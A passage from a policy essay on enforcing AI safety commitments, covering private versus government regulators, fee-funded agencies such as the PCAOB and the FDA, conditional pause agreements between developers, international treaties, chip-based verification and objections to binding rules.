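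Under Dean Ball's framework, developers could choose to be certified by private regulators, which would give them a safe harbour from some lawsuits. The government would audit these regulators periodically and revoke their licences for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills also use independent verifiers, but the government keeps the final power to block a model. In endorsements of the July bill collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, argues for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" because technology changes faster than written rules.

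Competition between private regulators helps only if the government can tell a good one from a lax one. This is feasible for common harms, such as dangerous medical advice from chatbots, but very hard for disasters. If a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance, the lax regulator would still have about a 95 per cent chance of a clean record after five years. It would probably also have won more clients because its inspections were cheaper.

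Private oversight of medical devices failed in one European case. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a private certifier it paid, approved its quality system. The company usually knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. Governments could reduce the risk of such failures in AI by assigning private regulators to developers at random, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, and by rechecking a sample of the regulators' work. However, both fixes need government experts, and a shortage of them was the main reason for using private firms.

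The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with roughly five leading laboratories to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Private firms would make more sense if regulation later extended to hundreds of developers.

### Making the industry pay for enforcement

A regulator with 200 specialists would need $100 million a year if each specialist costs $500,000, including computing and other costs. If the six Accord companies split this equally, each would pay about $17 million, which is less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's spring 2026 revenue. New York already plans to charge developers for its new office. Keeping a regulator independent of the companies that fund it is harder than raising the money, and two US agencies have decades of experience with this problem.

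#### The audit regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after accounting frauds destroyed Enron and WorldCom. It inspects firms that audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from the work. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025. Most of that comes from a compulsory charge on brokers and on listed companies, which pay in proportion to their market value. The auditors it inspects pay very little. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the budget, and the PCAOB spends its fines on scholarships for accounting students, so it gains nothing by punishing more firms.

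In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments had refused to allow inspections. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups could differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful.

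Fee funding did not keep the PCAOB's staff independent. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect, then improved its paperwork on some of them. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and other misconduct. Advance notice of a regulator's tests would be just as useful to an AI developer, so rules on staff moving between regulators and developers may matter more than how the regulator is funded.

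#### Drug-review fees

The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, and companies also pay yearly fees. Congress must renew the system every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including how quickly it should finish reviews.

Reviews became much faster, which benefited patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some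 of the data.

An agency funded by company fees can be captured without anyone being corrupt. Companies that pay for reviews ask for quick ones, and an agency that needs their support to renew its funding will measure itself by speed. A law on AI could avoid much of this by fixing the fee formula in the statute and keeping companies out of negotiations over the agency's goals. Charging the companies' customers, as the PCAOB does, is less practical because a fee on every business that uses AI would be complicated to collect. Because an AI regulator would have only half a dozen large payers, it should also hold a year or two of funding in reserve, so that no company could threaten its budget by withholding payment during a lawsuit.

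### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it would not pause alone. A conditional commitment is meant to address this problem by binding each developer only once its rivals are bound too. OpenAI included an early version in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter described a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" but named nobody to estimate that chance, so OpenAI can always say that the condition has not been met.

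OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If other developers copied this clause, one careless developer could loosen the rules for all of them.

A usable trigger needs named members, a measurable event and somebody neutral to declare it. It might say:

> Starting 30 days after the Verifier certifies that Companies A to F have accepted this duty, no member may begin a training run above 10^27 operations without the Verifier's approval. A member that breaches this duty must stop the run and pay 5 per cent of its yearly revenue. The other members remain bound unless the run continues for 60 days.

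The last sentence matters most because the 60 days give the Verifier time to stop a cheat before the other members decide that they have to catch up. Suppose each of six members has a 95 per cent chance of complying for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all six comply is 0.95^6, or about 74 per cent. If any breach released everyone at once, the agreement would collapse in roughly one year in four, or nearly one year in two with twelve members.

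The Verifier would need a list of each member's chips, records of how it used them and the right to visit data centres without warning. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 317,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, assuming each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, and would be difficult to hide from an inspector. But the same limit would allow more capable models as methods improved. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run under the limit 18 months later could achieve what had earlier required almost five times as much computing power.

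Agreements like this can also fail even if no member cheats. A company outside the group may overtake its members, and members may suspect each other because the evidence is confidential. If the agreement has a fixed end date, each member will prepare to race the day after it ends, and some may start early. Private companies would also face antitrust risk, so it is safer to put the trigger in a statute. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities could impose one limit on every US developer at once, but it would not bind a rival in China.

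### Agreements between states

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later several of them, including the United States and China, still have not. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only 11 ratifications, from countries representing two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals, and took effect in 1989. It also restricted trade with countries outside it, so joining became more attractive as others joined. An AI treaty would probably do better with a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, provided that the first members included the countries where the leading developers work.

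The main AI treaty so far is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention requires states to assess AI's risks to human rights and provide remedies, but lets each state choose how to apply the principles to private companies. It largely exempts national security and research. Members report to a conference of the parties and are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No international body can inspect a developer or penalise a state, so the convention does little to make a safety commitment binding unless a country writes it into national law.

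Talks between the United States and China have produced even less that is enforceable. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details. Without agreed limits, there is nothing to verify or punish. Talks can still be useful, because a government that can ask about a suspicious incident is less likely to assume the worst.

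AI chips might eventually provide evidence of whether developers are keeping their commitments. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would check whether the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. They could then detect a forbidden run without watching it. The method requires secure chips, a complete list of who owns them and a place where inspectors can check the records without stealing secrets. It also requires trust in the hardware, which is missing. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. A chip designed in one country to report on laboratories in another would raise the same suspicion unless both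 countries could examine the design.

### Objections to binding rules

Legislators may set the rules too early and write tests into law that soon go out of date. Congress can largely avoid this by requiring testing in the statute and letting the regulator choose and revise the tests. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the statute would have to grant that discretion explicitly. If the law expired after five years, Congress would have to reconsider it, but companies would also know when to focus their lobbying.

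Binding rules can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and the suppliers' market became about 17 per cent more concentrated. The June draft of the Great American AI Act limited its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to ArcaMax. That protects small companies, but a small company with a very capable model could cause great harm. It would be safer to base the duty to test on the model rather than on the developer's revenue, and have the regulator pay for small developers' tests. The FDA does something similar by waiving the fee for many small companies' first drug application.

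A developer's threat to move abroad is weaker against rules on sales than against rules on research. A developer that wants American or European customers has to follow American or European rules wherever it is based, just as foreign drug companies apply to the FDA. It could still train a model and use it internally in a country with no rules, but this would be expensive, because large data centres are slow to move and the United States can restrict exports of the chips that fill them. Moving might become worthwhile if a national law imposed a year-long pause rather than a six-week review. Only an international agreement would fully solve that problem, and none is close.

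The hardest objection is that a government official who can keep a model off the market can also punish a company for its politics. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. In June, after the administration imposed export controls on a new model, Trahan complained that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. Formal rules would at least give a company something to cite in court, but the Commerce Secretary would still be a political appointee whom the President could dismiss.

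This worry is the best defence of Anthropic's narrow draft, since an official with few grounds for blocking a model has fewer excuses for abusing the power. Congress could get much of that protection without waiting until disaster is imminent by requiring stronger evidence for longer delays. The regulator might block a model for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, giving written reasons, and then have to persuade a judge that the danger justified a longer ban. A company could still lose a month to a vindictive official. The judge would also have to evaluate highly technical evidence quickly, perhaps with help from experts whom neither side had chosen.
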